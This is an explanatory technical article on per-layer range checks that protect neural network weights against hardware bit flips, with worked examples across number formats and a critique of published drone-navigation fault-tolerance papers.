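# Range checks on neural network weights as a defence against hardware bit flips

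## How bit flips change stored weights

A trained neural network consists largely of stored numbers called weights. A particle strike or a dip in supply voltage can cause a bit flip, which turns a stored 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Many flips change a weight so little that the network's output stays the same, but others turn a small weight into a huge one. A range check is a low-overhead safeguard against these large changes that compares each weight with an interval recorded after training. *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems* (Wan, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) applied such a check to simulated drones that steer by neural network. *FRL-FI* (Wan, Anwar and colleagues, 2022) applied it to groups of drones that learn together.

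### Weights, layers and reuse

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each unit of a layer takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. With three inputs the formula is

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b).

A common choice for f is ReLU, which replaces any negative sum with zero. The x and y values, called activations, change with every input. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same during inference, when the device runs the network on each new image or sensor reading. Nearly all of this work consists of multiply-and-accumulate (MAC) operations, each of which multiplies a weight by an activation and adds the product to a running total.

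If a fault changes a weight from w to w′, the sum changes by (w′ − w)·x. The damage therefore grows with the size of the change in the weight, and there is none when the activation x is zero. The damage also grows with the number of sums that contain the weight, which depends heavily on the type of layer.

In a fully connected layer, every unit has its own weight for every input, so each weight is used in one sum per image. A convolutional layer, the standard type for images, slides a small block of weights (a filter) across the image and uses the same block at every position. A filter of 3 × 3 weights that slides over a 100 × 100 image produces 98 × 98 = 9,604 sums, and each of its nine weights is used in all of them. *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (Sze, Chen and colleagues, 2017) lists counts for real networks that show the same contrast. AlexNet, an image classifier from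 2012, has 2.3 million weights in its convolutional layers and performs 666 million multiply-accumulate operations (MACs) with them per image, so it uses each weight about 290 times on average. Its fully connected layers have 58.6 million weights and perform 58.6 million MACs, one per weight. VGG-16, a deeper classifier, uses each convolutional weight about 1,040 times per image on average.

A convolutional layer reuses each weight across an output map, so one flipped bit in a weight can disturb the whole map. In their 2021 drone simulations, Wan and colleagues found that transient faults in weights did more harm than those in activations, and they attribute the difference to this reuse. Reuse can't be the only factor, though, because the most fragile layer of their network was the last one before the drone's choice of action, a fully connected layer that uses each weight only once per input.

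### Passing faults, lasting faults

A transient fault, or soft error, has a temporary cause and does not damage the hardware. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2024) lists, among the causes at ground level, cosmic neutrons that strike the silicon and alpha particles from traces of radioactive material in the chip. Smaller transistors and lower supply voltages make the problem worse. Radiation engineers call it a single event upset when one particle corrupts stored information, and a multiple bit upset when several bits change together.

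Permanent faults come from physical defects, often from manufacturing. The usual model is a bit stuck at 0 or 1. Rewriting the memory doesn't fix a stuck bit, but the bit does no harm as long as the correct value matches it.

A transient fault has a brief cause, but the wrong value it leaves can last a long time, depending on where the flip occurs. At each step, a navigating drone takes a new camera frame, runs the network and chooses an action. Wan and colleagues distinguish flips in memory from flips in the read register, the small store that holds a value just fetched from memory. A flip in the register affects only the current step, because the next step fetches a correct copy. If the flip is in memory, every later step uses the wrong weight until something rewrites it, which doesn't happen during inference because the device only reads its weights. A wrong activation lasts only until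 the next frame overwrites it.

Even within one step, a bit flip in a register can affect many multiplications. Some neural network chips use what Sze and colleagues call a weight-stationary design, which saves energy by keeping a weight in a local register for as many multiplications as possible. If a bit flipped before the first of these multiplications, all of them would use the wrong weight.

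### How researchers count and provoke faults

The bit error rate (BER) is the probability that any one bit is flipped. A network with a million 16-bit weights has 16 million weight bits, so a BER of 10⁻⁴ means about 1,600 wrong bits on average. BER describes how corrupted the memory is when the network runs, not how long the errors took to build up. Reliability engineers measure the frequency of failures in failures in time (FIT), where one FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. Wan and colleagues note in the 2022 paper that conventional computing systems typically require a BER below 10⁻¹⁵, but their experiments test much higher rates, with low-voltage memory in mind.

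A silent data corruption (SDC) is a wrong output that appears without any error message. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2025) counts an SDC in a classifier whenever a fault changes the top-ranked label, even if the change happens to correct a mistake. The paper also uses a looser test, in which the new top label must fall outside the original top five, and two tests based on a shift of more than 10% or 20% in the confidence score. A drone has no single correct label per frame, so navigation studies measure how often it reaches a goal or how far it flies before a collision.

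Real bit flips are too rare to wait for, so researchers use fault injection, in which they flip bits on purpose, run the network and compare the result with a clean run. For weights, the injection can be static, with the stored values corrupted before inference begins. Activations don't exist until the network runs, so their faults must be injected dynamically, during the computation. The outcome depends heavily on which bit flips, so researchers learn almost nothing from one trial. Li and colleagues injected 3,000 random faults into each hardware component, one per run. Wan and colleagues repeated each experiment 1,000 times in a simple maze and 100 times in the drone simulator.

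Most of these experiments flip bits independently and uniformly at random. According to *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026), however, errors in DRAM, the main memory of most computers, often come in bursts that follow the chip's internal wiring, and a single defective driver circuit can corrupt 32 bits in one access. Aiming a particle beam at a real chip produces more realistic faults, but *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) cautions that beam tests alone may reveal too little about how a fault propagates to guide the choice of protection.

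### Three ways to write a weight in bits

How far a flip moves a weight depends on the number format. Fixed-point formats use a set number of bits for the part before the binary point and the rest for the fraction. In the notation Q(sign, integer, fraction), Q(1,4,11) has one sign bit, four integer bits and eleven fraction bits. In two's complement, the standard encoding for signed integers, the leading bit has a negative value. The sixteen bits of Q(1,4,11) are therefore worth −16, 8, 4, 2, 1, ½, ¼ and so on down to 1/2048, and the number is the sum of the values of the bits set to 1. The format covers −16 to just under 16 in steps of 1/2048.

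The weight 0.25 has a single 1, in the ¼ place. The weight −0.25 is stored as −16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼, so its pattern begins with a row of 1s. In general, weights near zero begin with a row of 0s if they are positive and a row of 1s if they are negative.

Wan and colleagues counted 7.17 times as many 0 bits as 1 bits in the weights of their maze network. This is a little puzzling, because an even mix of small positive and negative weights in two's complement would give roughly equal numbers. A large share of weights at exactly zero would explain the count, and they describe the weights as sparse. A surplus of positive weights would also explain it.

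Floating point works like scientific notation. A number has a sign bit s, an exponent e that sets its size, and a mantissa m that holds the digits, and its value is

(−1)ˢ × 2^(e − 127) × 1.m.

The 16-bit format bfloat16 uses one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits. The ordinary 32-bit format has the same exponent field and a 23-bit mantissa. Any weight smaller than 2 in absolute value has a 0 in the top exponent bit. For example, 0.25 equals 2⁻², so its stored exponent is 125, or 01111101 in binary. If the top bit flips to 1, the exponent rises by 128, which multiplies an ordinary weight by 2¹²⁸. Ko and colleagues give the example of 0.5, which becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Abushahla, Varam and colleagues (2025) observe in *Quantized Neural Networks for Microcontrollers* that the 32-bit range, roughly 10⁻³⁸ to 10³⁸, typically exceeds what inference needs.

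The third format stores each weight as an 8-bit integer q between −128 and 127, plus one scale factor s that the whole layer shares. The real weight is s × q. *Trained Quantization Thresholds for Accurate and Efficient Fixed-Point Inference* (2019) uses this scheme with a single scale for each block of weights; other designs give each channel of a layer its own scale. The simplest way to choose the scale is to fit it to the smallest and largest weights. If the largest absolute weight in a layer is 1.27, a scale of 0.01 maps 1.27 to 127 and 0.25 to 25. When the scale is a power of two, the result is ordinary fixed point again, with the binary point moved to suit the layer.

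The table shows 0.25 and −0.25 in each format, with spaces between the fields. The last column shows what 0.25 becomes when the highest bit below the sign bit flips.

| Format | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q(1,4,11) | 0 0000 01000000000 | 1 1111 11000000000 | 8.25 |
| bfloat16 | 0 01111101 0000000 | 1 01111101 0000000 | about 8.5 × 10³⁷ |
| 8-bit integer, scale 0.01 | 00011001 | 11100111 | 0.89 |

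The 8-bit result is wrong by a factor of more than three, yet it is smaller than some weights already in the layer. Fitting the scale tightly leaves almost no headroom between the largest weight in use and the largest number the format can represent. This limits the damage a flip can do, but it also makes the flipped value look normal.

### The usual protections and their price

An error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra check bits alongside the data. When the hardware reads the data back, it recomputes the check bits, and a mismatch reveals an error and, within limits, its position. The common baseline corrects any single wrong bit in a protected word and detects any two, but cannot correct them. Current GPU memories set aside 2 bytes of check bits for every 32 bytes of data, an overhead of 6.25%, while some practical failures corrupt up to 4 bytes of the same block, according to Ko and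 colleagues. ECC also protects only stored data. Li and colleagues point out that once ECC protects the buffers, the latches that carry values through the arithmetic circuits become the weak point.

Dual modular redundancy (DMR) runs two copies of a circuit and compares their outputs. A mismatch shows that something failed, but not which copy is right. Triple modular redundancy (TMR) adds a third copy and takes a majority vote, so the two correct copies outvote a single faulty one. Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso (2026) write in *ESupNNet* that this gives full fault tolerance in theory, at an overhead of more than twice the original resources. Designers can triplicate only the most critical layers, but they need a careful fault injection campaign to find those layers and a second one to confirm the result.

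Small devices often have little room for redundancy. According to Abushahla and colleagues, a microcontroller often has a few hundred kilobytes of memory and a power budget in the milliwatts, so a second copy of the network may not fit. On a drone, the extra hardware also adds weight and draws power, which slows the aircraft. Wan and colleagues estimated that, compared with their own range-based scheme, triple modular redundancy would therefore shorten the safe flight distance by 9.3% on the larger of two drones and by 87.8% on the DJI Spark, a small consumer model. These figures come from a performance model rather than from flights, and the reduction depends heavily on the airframe.

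Some cheaper methods avoid duplicate hardware. Engineers can inject faults during training so the network learns to tolerate them, but this means retraining a model that may already have passed validation. They can also build checksums into the arithmetic, but Cano-Páez and colleagues object that these protect the operations and are unsuitable for errors in the stored weights.

Exact protection treats all bits alike. In a Q(1,4,11) weight, ECC repairs a flip in the last fraction bit, which changes the value by 1/2048, just as it repairs a flip in the highest integer bit, which changes it by 8. Wan and colleagues thought this much protection might be excessive for a navigation network, so they used range checks, which test a weight's value and let small errors through.

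## How the range check works

A range check needs setup after training and a test during inference. For the setup, the 2021 method of Wan and colleagues finds the smallest weight a and the largest weight b in each layer, multiplies both by 1.1, and stores (1.1a, 1.1b) as the interval for that layer. During inference, a detector compares weights with the interval for their layer. If a weight lies outside the interval, the detector raises an alarm and the device skips the operations around that weight.

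In 2022, Wan and colleagues reused the method for drones that learn together. Each drone trains its own copy of the network and sends the weights to a central server, which averages them and sends the result back, until all the drones have nearly the same network. During training, the drones sometimes try random actions. Wan and colleagues record the range of weights in each layer before the drones stop doing this and start always choosing the action their network rates highest.

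Training keeps changing the weights, so their range can only be recorded at or near the end of training. Until then, both papers detect faults by looking for a sudden fall in the reward (the score that the drone learns to maximise). In the 2021 maze experiments, a fall of more than 25% within 50 training episodes counted as a sign of a transient fault.

The recorded range also has to come from clean weights. If a fault has already turned 0.25 into 8.25 when the device records the minimum and maximum, 8.25 becomes the layer's largest weight and the check will accept anything up to 9.075.

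### The algorithm on a small layer

The pseudocode below puts the comparison right before each multiplication. The papers don't specify exactly where the comparison belongs, so this placement is one reasonable reading.

```
After training, with clean weights in memory:
    for each layer L:
        lower[L] = 1.1 × smallest weight in L
        upper[L] = 1.1 × largest weight in L

During inference, for each unit in layer L:
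    total = bias
    for each weight w and its input x:
        if w < lower[L] or w > upper[L]:
            raise alarm        (add nothing to total)
        else:
            total = total + w × x
    output f(total)
```

Suppose, for example, that a layer has one unit, eight weights and a bias of zero, stored in the Q(1,4,11) format. The smallest weight is −0.5 and the largest is 0.625, so the stored interval is (−0.55, 0.6875). After the setup, a particle strike flips the bit worth 4 in the fourth weight. The weight's bit pattern changes from 0 0000 00100000000 to 0 0100 00100000000, and its value changes from 0.125 to 4.125.

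| Trained weight | Weight in memory | Input | Result of check | Product added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | pass | 0.25 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | pass | −0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | pass | 0 |
| 0.125 | 4.125 | 1 | alarm | none |
| −0.25 | −0.25 | 1 | pass | −0.25 |
| 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.5 | pass | 0.3125 |
| 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 2 | pass | 0.125 |
| −0.125 | −0.125 | 1 | pass | −0.125 |

The sum is 0.1875 without the fault, 4.1875 with the fault and no check, and 0.0625 with both the fault and the check. The check reduces the error from 4 to 0.125.

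Skipping the product has the same effect as setting the weight to zero. Wan and colleagues justify this by noting that most weights are near zero and that small weights are the most likely to become outliers after a flip, so zero is a fair guess at the original value.

In their 2022 paper, Wan and colleagues write that an out-of-range weight triggers a "false alarm", by which they apparently mean an alarm about a false value. The term is confusing because it usually means an alarm about a value that no fault has changed, and the alarm in the table is correct.

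Some detectors respond to an alarm by repeating the calculation. *MAVFI* (2021), a fault-analysis framework for small drones by several of the same researchers, monitors the values that pass between the perception, planning and control stages of a conventional flight program. After an alarm, the drone runs a stage again, which takes about 289 milliseconds to update its obstacle map or 83 milliseconds to plan a new trajectory. This corrects a passing fault that spoiled one calculation, but not a flipped weight in memory, because the second run would read the same wrong weight. To restore the weight, the device would need a clean copy. In the 2022 system, Wan and colleagues have the server save a checkpoint for this purpose during training, but for inference they chose skipping, which needs no copy.

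### Why the check tests values

Wan and colleagues tested values instead of bits because many of the flips they injected had no effect on the final result or changed a value only slightly. A check on every bit would have flagged many faults that made no difference to the flight. The network's structure masks some faults. ReLU limits the damage when a bad weight pushes a sum far below zero, and max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch of a layer's output, can also discard a wrong value. Wan and colleagues say these two operations are why the first two convolutional layers of their drone network tolerated faults better than later layers.

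Testing values also saves memory. The drone network in the 2022 paper has three convolutional layers and two fully connected layers, so the check needs ten bounds, or 160 bits if each bound takes 16 bits. An error-correcting code with the 6.25% overhead of current GPU memories would need a million check bits for a million 16-bit weights. When Wan and colleagues write that their method needs no redundant bits, they mean bits attached to the weights. A fault can also hit the bounds. If the sign bit of the upper bound 0.6875 flips, the bound becomes −15.3125 and the detector flags all eight weights in the example. Neither paper discusses protecting the bounds, although keeping three copies of ten numbers would take very little memory.

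Neither paper explains why each layer has its own interval either, but separate intervals can catch faults that a single interval would miss. Suppose that one layer's weights lie between −0.1 and 0.1 and another's between −1.5 and 1.5. A single interval for the whole network would have to run from −1.65 to 1.65. If a fault then changed a weight in the narrow layer from 0.05 to 1.05, more than ten times that layer's largest normal weight, the check would accept it. With separate intervals, the narrow layer's limit would be 0.11, and the check would catch the fault.

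### The margin and its formula

An older detector for activations, by Li and colleagues, also uses a 10% margin, and the 2022 paper cites it as similar. Li and colleagues measure activations on a sample of representative inputs, and they explain that they widened their ranges to allow for unseen inputs. A new image may well produce a somewhat larger value than any in the sample.

This reason doesn't apply to weights. The setup reads every weight in the layer, and new inputs don't change the weights, so the original interval from a to b already contains every clean value. A margin would help if the device kept adjusting its weights after the setup, or rounded them differently when converting them to another format. Wan and colleagues give no reason for choosing 10%.

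The formula (1.1a, 1.1b), where a and b are a layer's smallest and largest weights, works only if a ≤ 0 and b ≥ 0. Multiplying by 1.1 lowers a negative number but raises a positive one, so a positive lower bound ends up above the smallest weight. For a layer whose weights run from 0.5 to 1.5, the formula gives the interval (0.55, 1.65), and the detector flags every clean weight between 0.5 and 0.55. This happens in every layer with only positive weights. Layers with only negative weights have the same problem at the upper bound. A layer whose weights run from −1.5 to −0.5 gets an upper bound of −0.55, which excludes −0.5.

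Li and colleagues write their range as [−X, Y] and the widened version as [−1.1X, 1.1Y]. The minus sign makes it fairly clear that they expect the lower end to be zero or less, and the version with a and b loses this hint. A formula that works for any layer is

lower = a − 0.1·|a|  and  upper = b + 0.1·|b|.

For the layer from 0.5 to 1.5, this gives (0.45, 1.65). When a is negative and b is positive, it gives the same result as the published formula. Another option is to widen both ends by a tenth of the distance between them, which gives (0.4, 1.6) here and leaves some margin even when one end of the range is zero.

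The defect probably did no harm in the drone experiments. Wan and colleagues report that most of their weights lie around zero, and a layer with thousands of such weights will almost always contain both signs. The defect matters more for small groups of numbers. If a designer gave each 3 × 3 filter its own interval, and positive and negative weights were equally likely and independent, about one filter in 256 would have nine weights of the same sign. A designer would also need the corrected formula to check the scale factors in normalisation layers, which usually start training at 1 and often stay positive.

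### Comparing only the sign and integer bits

The detector in the 2021 paper compares only the sign and integer bits of each weight, because Wan and colleagues found that the fraction bits have little effect on the result. In Q(1,4,11), this reduces the comparison from sixteen bits to five.

Dropping the fraction bits of a two's complement number rounds it down to a whole number. The weight 0.25 starts with 00000, so it becomes 0, and −0.25 starts with 11111, so it becomes −16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = −1. Every weight from 0 to just below 1 starts with 00000, and every weight from −1 to just below 0 starts with 11111.

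The device has to round the bounds down in the same way. In the example layer, −0.55 becomes −1 and 0.6875 becomes 0. If the device rounded only the weights, the detector would flag every small negative weight in the layer. For example, a clean weight of −0.05 would become −1, which is below the lower bound of −0.55.

With both bounds rounded down, the detector accepts only −1 and 0, which are 11111 and 00000 in binary. The range check therefore tests whether the five leading bits are equal, which a circuit can do with a few logic gates and no stored bounds.

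The shortcut also makes the effective limit 1, whatever the margin. A margin of 50% would put the bounds of the example layer at −0.75 and 0.9375, which also round down to −1 and 0. If a fault flips the ½ bit of the first weight, 0.25 becomes 0.75. A full comparison flags 0.75 because it exceeds the upper bound of 0.6875, but the shortcut accepts it because its first five bits are still 00000.

All this holds as long as the widened bounds stay between −1 and 1, so no weight may be larger than about 0.909 in absolute value. In layers with larger weights, the 10% margin sometimes does nothing and sometimes moves the limit by a whole unit:

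| Largest weight in layer | 1.1 × largest weight | Shortcut without margin accepts values below | Shortcut with margin accepts values below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.625 | 0.6875 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 1.045 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.65 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.9 | 2.09 | 2 | 3 |

The shortcut can also hide the defect in the margin formula. For the layer from 0.5 to 1.5, the faulty lower bound of 0.55 and the clean weight 0.5 both round down to 0, so the weight passes. But for a layer that starts at 1.9, the lower bound of 2.09 rounds down to 2 and the clean weight 1.9 rounds down to 1, so the detector flags the weight.

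*MAVFI* uses a similar shortcut for 64-bit floating-point numbers. Its detectors check only the sign and exponent bits, because errors in the mantissa change a value very little. The exponent records the nearest power of two at or below a number's absolute value, so a detector can distinguish 0.25 from 0.5 but not from 0.3. For small numbers, this is much finer than rounding to whole numbers.

Wan and colleagues don't mention the shortcut in the 2022 paper. If they compared full values there, the margin had an effect that it mostly lacked in 2021, and the two detectors would treat the change from 0.25 to 0.75 differently. The maze networks in both papers use 8-bit weights, but neither paper states how many of those bits are integer bits.

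### Details the papers leave open

Wan and colleagues don't say when their method checks the weights, so a programmer reproducing it would first have to decide. The device could scan all the weights once at start-up, repeat the scan at intervals, or check each weight whenever it fetches one from memory. Their experiments can't show which is best, because they flipped the weight bits before inference began, and a single scan at start-up would have found every outlier that a constant check could find. On a real drone, bits can also flip during flight, and a start-up scan would miss those flips.

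Checking weights more often takes more computation. AlexNet has about 61 million weights and performs about 725 million multiplications per image. Testing each weight once per image would take about 61 million checks, while testing before every multiplication, as in the pseudocode, would take about twelve times as many. But if a chip tests a weight only as it arrives from memory and then holds it in a register for many multiplications, the test will miss any flip that happens in the register.

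"Operations around" a value is also vague. In the narrowest reading, which the pseudocode uses, the device skips each product that involves the flagged weight. In a broader reading, it discards the whole sum, so the unit in the example would output 0. In a still broader one, it drops the entire filter. The narrow reading fits the published reasoning best. Wan and colleagues argue that the lost weight was probably small, which is a reason to replace that weight with zero but not to discard the seven correct products beside it.

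*CREATE* (2026), a chip and software design for robots that run at reduced voltage, specifies when a related check happens and how much it corrects. The chip multiplies matrices on a grid of 128 × 128 small arithmetic units and adds the products down each column. At the foot of each column, a comparator tests each final sum against a known bound, and a switch called a multiplexer replaces the sum with zero if it is out of range. This also discards every correct product in that sum. The check covers only these results, and the design relies on error-correcting codes to keep the weights in memory intact.

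The navigation papers don't describe what happens to a flagged weight. If the device leaves it in memory, the detector has to catch it again on every later frame. Overwriting the weight with zero would permanently fix a transient fault, but it wouldn't fix a high bit stuck at 1, so the detector would have to keep skipping that weight for as long as the chip was in use.

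## Which bit flips push a weight out of range

In a fixed-point format, a bit flip changes a weight by exactly the value of the flipped bit. The range check detects the flip only if this change puts the weight outside the bounds, so a designer can work out in advance which flips it will detect. This depends mainly on how much wider the format's range is than the range of the layer's weights.

### All sixteen flips of three weights

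The table shows every single-bit flip of the weights 0.05, −0.05 and 0.4 in an example Q(1,4,11) layer whose weights run from −0.6 to 0.6. With the 10% margin, the bounds are −0.66 and 0.66, and outliers are in bold. The format can't represent the three weights exactly, so the flips start from the nearest values it can represent (102/2048, −102/2048 and 819/2048).

| Value of flipped bit | 0.05 becomes | −0.05 becomes | 0.4 becomes |
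|---|---|---|---|
| −16 (sign) | **−15.95** | **15.95** | **−15.60** |
| 8 | **8.05** | **−8.05** | **8.40** |
| 4 | **4.05** | **−4.05** | **4.40** |
| 2 | **2.05** | **−2.05** | **2.40** |
| 1 | **1.05** | **−1.05** | **1.40** |
| 1/2 | 0.550 | −0.550 | **0.900** |
| 1/4 | 0.300 | −0.300 | 0.150 |
| 1/8 | 0.175 | −0.175 | 0.275 |
| 1/16 | 0.112 | −0.112 | 0.462 |
| 1/32 | 0.019 | −0.019 | 0.431 |
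| 1/64 | 0.034 | −0.034 | 0.384 |
| 1/128 | 0.058 | −0.058 | 0.392 |
| 1/256 | 0.054 | −0.054 | 0.404 |
| 1/512 | 0.048 | −0.048 | 0.402 |
| 1/1024 | 0.049 | −0.051 | 0.399 |
| 1/2048 | 0.050 | −0.049 | 0.399 |

For the weights 0.05 and −0.05, flipping the sign bit or any of the four integer bits produces an outlier, but flipping any of the eleven fraction bits doesn't. For 0.4, flipping the ½ bit also produces an outlier, 0.9, which brings the total to six. A detector that compares only the sign and integer bits, like the one in the 2021 paper, would accept 0.9.

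By the same arithmetic, the layer's weights up to about 0.16 in absolute value have five flips that produce outliers, and weights from there to about 0.535 have six. The largest weights have seven, because adding either ¼ or ⅛ takes them past the bound.

The five flips out of sixteen that a range check covers cause nearly all the expected squared error. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues, 2026) derives the expected error when each bit of a two's complement weight flips independently with probability p. When p is small, the expected squared error of a weight is close to p times the sum of the squared bit values. In Q(1,4,11), that sum is 341.33, and the sign bit and four integer bits contribute 341 of it, or 99.9%.

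The check can still miss a fairly large change. The flip from 0.05 to 0.55 passes, although it makes the weight eleven times as large and adds 0.5 to it, which is almost the size of the largest weight in the layer.

### Are small weights more likely to become outliers?

The argument for skipping depends partly on a claim by Wan and colleagues that small weights are more likely to become outliers, which they attribute to two's complement. In 2022 they repeated the claim but also wrote that "values with high magnitude are more likely to be outliers". The second statement makes sense if it describes weights after a fault. The claim about small weights has two possible meanings, and only one is correct.

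In the table, a flip in a large weight is more likely to produce an outlier than a flip in a small one, which is the opposite of what a literal reading suggests. A random flip turns 0.05 into an outlier with probability 5/16 and 0.4 with probability 6/16. If the detector compares only sign and integer bits, the probability is 5/16 for every weight in the layer. Small weights also don't move further when a bit flips. In Bacellar and colleagues' formula, the variance of the error for a B-bit integer weight is p(1 − p)(4ᴮ − 1)/3, which doesn't depend on the weight's value.

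Every weight in this layer, including 0.6, has the same five leading bits in two's complement, so the identical leading bits of small weights make no difference here.

The claim could also mean that a weight the detector has flagged was probably small before the fault. This is true, and it is all that skipping requires. By Bayes' rule,

P(small | flagged) = P(flagged | small) × P(small) / [P(flagged | small) × P(small) + P(flagged | large) × P(large)].

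The share of small weights, P(small), has to be measured on real networks. Guan, Ning and colleagues (2019) counted the weights of nine image classifiers in *In-Place Zero-Space Memory Protection for CNN*, using an 8-bit format in which the largest weight becomes 127. The share of weights with absolute values below 32, about a quarter of the maximum, ranged from 95.09% (AlexNet) to 99.76% (ResNet34). In the example layer, this corresponds to absolute values below about 0.15, and all such weights have five flips that produce outliers.

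With AlexNet's share of small weights, and with seven such flips for every large weight, the rule gives

(5/16 × 0.9509) / (5/16 × 0.9509 + 7/16 × 0.0491) ≈ 0.933.

So at least 93% of flagged weights would have been small, or 99.7% using ResNet34's share. Both figures are slightly lower than the share of small weights in the network as a whole. An alarm is therefore no evidence that the weight was small. Zero is a good replacement simply because most weights are near zero, whatever the encoding. How well these percentages apply to a drone's network depends on how similar its weights are to those of image classifiers.

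Wan and colleagues call this property sparsity. Chip designers usually use that word for weights that are exactly zero, because a chip can leave those out of the calculation, but the argument for skipping depends only on weights being near zero. A network can have many weights near zero and few that are exactly zero. Shi, Jain and colleagues (2025) note in *BitWave* that exact zeros are generally scarce in 8-bit networks whose training did not encourage them.

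### Explaining the surplus of 0 bits

The maze network has 7.17 times as many 0 bits as 1 bits. An even mix of small positive and negative weights can't produce that surplus of 0s in two's complement, so it matters whether weights are exactly zero or just small. In one layer of the image classifier ResNet18, for example, Shi and colleagues found that small negative weights filled the leading bit positions with 1s.

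*A Bit Level Weight Reordering Strategy Based on Column Similarity* (2025) offers a simple way to estimate how many exact zeros the ratio would need. It assumes that a share z of the weights is exactly zero and that the bits of all other weights are 0 half the time. The share of 0 bits is then

z + (1 − z)/2 = (1 + z)/2.

A ratio of 7.17 to 1 means that 87.8% of the bits are 0, which would require about three quarters of the weights to be exactly zero (z ≈ 0.755). By comparison, Shi and colleagues report that 20% of the weights in their ResNet18 layer are zero.

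Coarse rounding could produce that many zeros. If each eight-bit weight in the maze network had one sign bit and four integer bits, as in Q(1,4,11), only three bits would remain for the fraction. The smallest step would be ⅛, and every weight below 1/16 in absolute value would round to zero. This is only a guess, because the actual split is unknown.

Sign-magnitude encoding might also explain part of the surplus of 0s, although Wan and colleagues say they use two's complement. In sign-magnitude form, the first bit gives the sign and the others give the absolute value, so small negative weights have 0s right after the sign bit. *SparseCol* (2026), a chip design, converts symmetrically quantized weights from two's complement to this form without loss. Each nonzero weight has at least one 1 in its magnitude, and the sign bit adds 0.5 on average if half of them are negative. The reported ratio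 leaves only 0.98 ones per 8-bit weight, so even in this form at least 35% of the weights would have to be zero.

Which direction of flip does more harm depends on how many weights are positive, negative or exactly zero. The weight −0.05 becomes an outlier only when a 1 changes to a 0, and 0.05 only when a 0 changes to a 1. With equal numbers of small positive and negative weights, neither direction should be much worse. Wan and colleagues found that flips from 0 to 1 did more damage, which fits a network with many exact zeros, because every bit in a zero weight is 0 and can only flip to 1. Their result may not apply to a fixed-point network with few zeros.

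### Floating-point weights

In floating point, a flip in the exponent multiplies the weight instead of adding to it. The next table does the same for the 32-bit format, again with bounds of ±0.66. Bit 0 is the last bit of the mantissa, and bit 31 is the sign.

| Flipped bit | 0.05 becomes | 0.4 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 31 (sign) | −0.05 | −0.4 |
| 30 (top exponent bit) | **1.7 × 10³⁷** | **1.4 × 10³⁸** |
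| 29 | 2.7 × 10⁻²¹ | 2.2 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 28 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 9.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 27 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 26 | 0.0002 | 0.0016 |
| 25 | **0.8** | 0.025 |
| 24 | 0.0125 | **1.6** |
| 23 (last exponent bit) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 22 (top mantissa bit) | 0.034 | 0.275 |

The remaining 22 mantissa bits produce no outliers for either weight, so the check catches two of the 32 possible flips. In bfloat16, the same two exponent flips produce outliers, so the check catches two of 16. The other common 16-bit format, float16, has only five exponent bits. Flipping the top one multiplies a small weight by 65,536, which turns 0.05 into about 3,300, still far out of range.

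Most exponent flips shrink the weight, because bits 29 to 26 are already 1 in ordinary weights. Flipping bit 30 pushes any weight below 2 out of range unless it was zero or extremely small. Flipping a lower exponent bit produces an outlier only if the bit was 0 and the weight was large enough. For example, flipping bit 25 from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 16, so the result exceeds a limit of 0.66 only if the weight was above about 0.041. Ko and colleagues point out that even a large factor can produce a small absolute error when the original value is small.

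The sign bit is the most dangerous bit in fixed point, but in floating point flipping it only changes w to −w. If the bounds are symmetric around zero, the check can never catch this flip, because −w is in range whenever w is. A flip from 0.6 to −0.6 would change the weight by 1.2, more than twice the largest change the check can miss in Q(1,4,11).

Flipping the top exponent bit of a weight between 1 and 2 changes its stored exponent from 01111111 to 11111111, which the format reserves for infinity and NaN ("not a number"). A weight of exactly 1 becomes infinity, and any other weight in this range becomes NaN. Every comparison with NaN is false, so a check that rejects weights below the lower bound or above the upper bound will miss it, and every sum that includes it will also be NaN. The programmer can avoid this by accepting a weight only if it is at least the lower bound and at most the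 upper bound.

Experiments on real networks broadly agree with the table. In *Bi-LORD*, Azziz, Ruospo and colleagues (2025) injected 600 faults at each of the 32 bit positions in LeNet-5, a small network for reading handwritten digits whose 61,706 parameters all lie between −1 and 1. At least half of the faults in bit 30 greatly reduced accuracy. Faults at the other positions had little or no effect, apart from a few outliers. Bits 29 to 26 were almost always 1, as expected, so flipping them shrank the weight to almost nothing. A range check can't detect these flips, but they caused no significant loss of accuracy.

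*Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (2025) looks only at flips that reduce accuracy by more than 10%. Bit 30 accounted for about 93% of these flips in a model called Base and 91.43% in LeNet. Most of the others in these two models were in bits 25 and 26. These bits are 0 in some ordinary weights, and flipping them to 1 multiplies the weight by 16 and 256 respectively. In ResNet18, a few damaging flips also occurred in bits 28 and 29. These bits are normally 1, and flipping one can enlarge a weight only if the weight is extremely small or at least 2.

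*Encoding Weights of Irregular Sparsity for Fixed-to-Fixed Model Compression* (2021) confirms that, in a Transformer, exponent bit 30 is usually 0 and exponent bits 29 to 27 are usually 1. *Functional Error Correction for Robust Neural Networks* (2020) found that a ResNet-18 image classifier's accuracy fell sharply after flips from 0 to 1 but hardly changed after flips from 1 to 0. In floating point, this difference doesn't depend on a surplus of zero weights, because positive and negative weights use the same exponent patterns.

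### 8-bit weights with no headroom

When a designer fits the scale of an 8-bit format to the largest absolute weight M in the layer, as Guan and colleagues do, each weight w becomes

q = round(127 × w / M).

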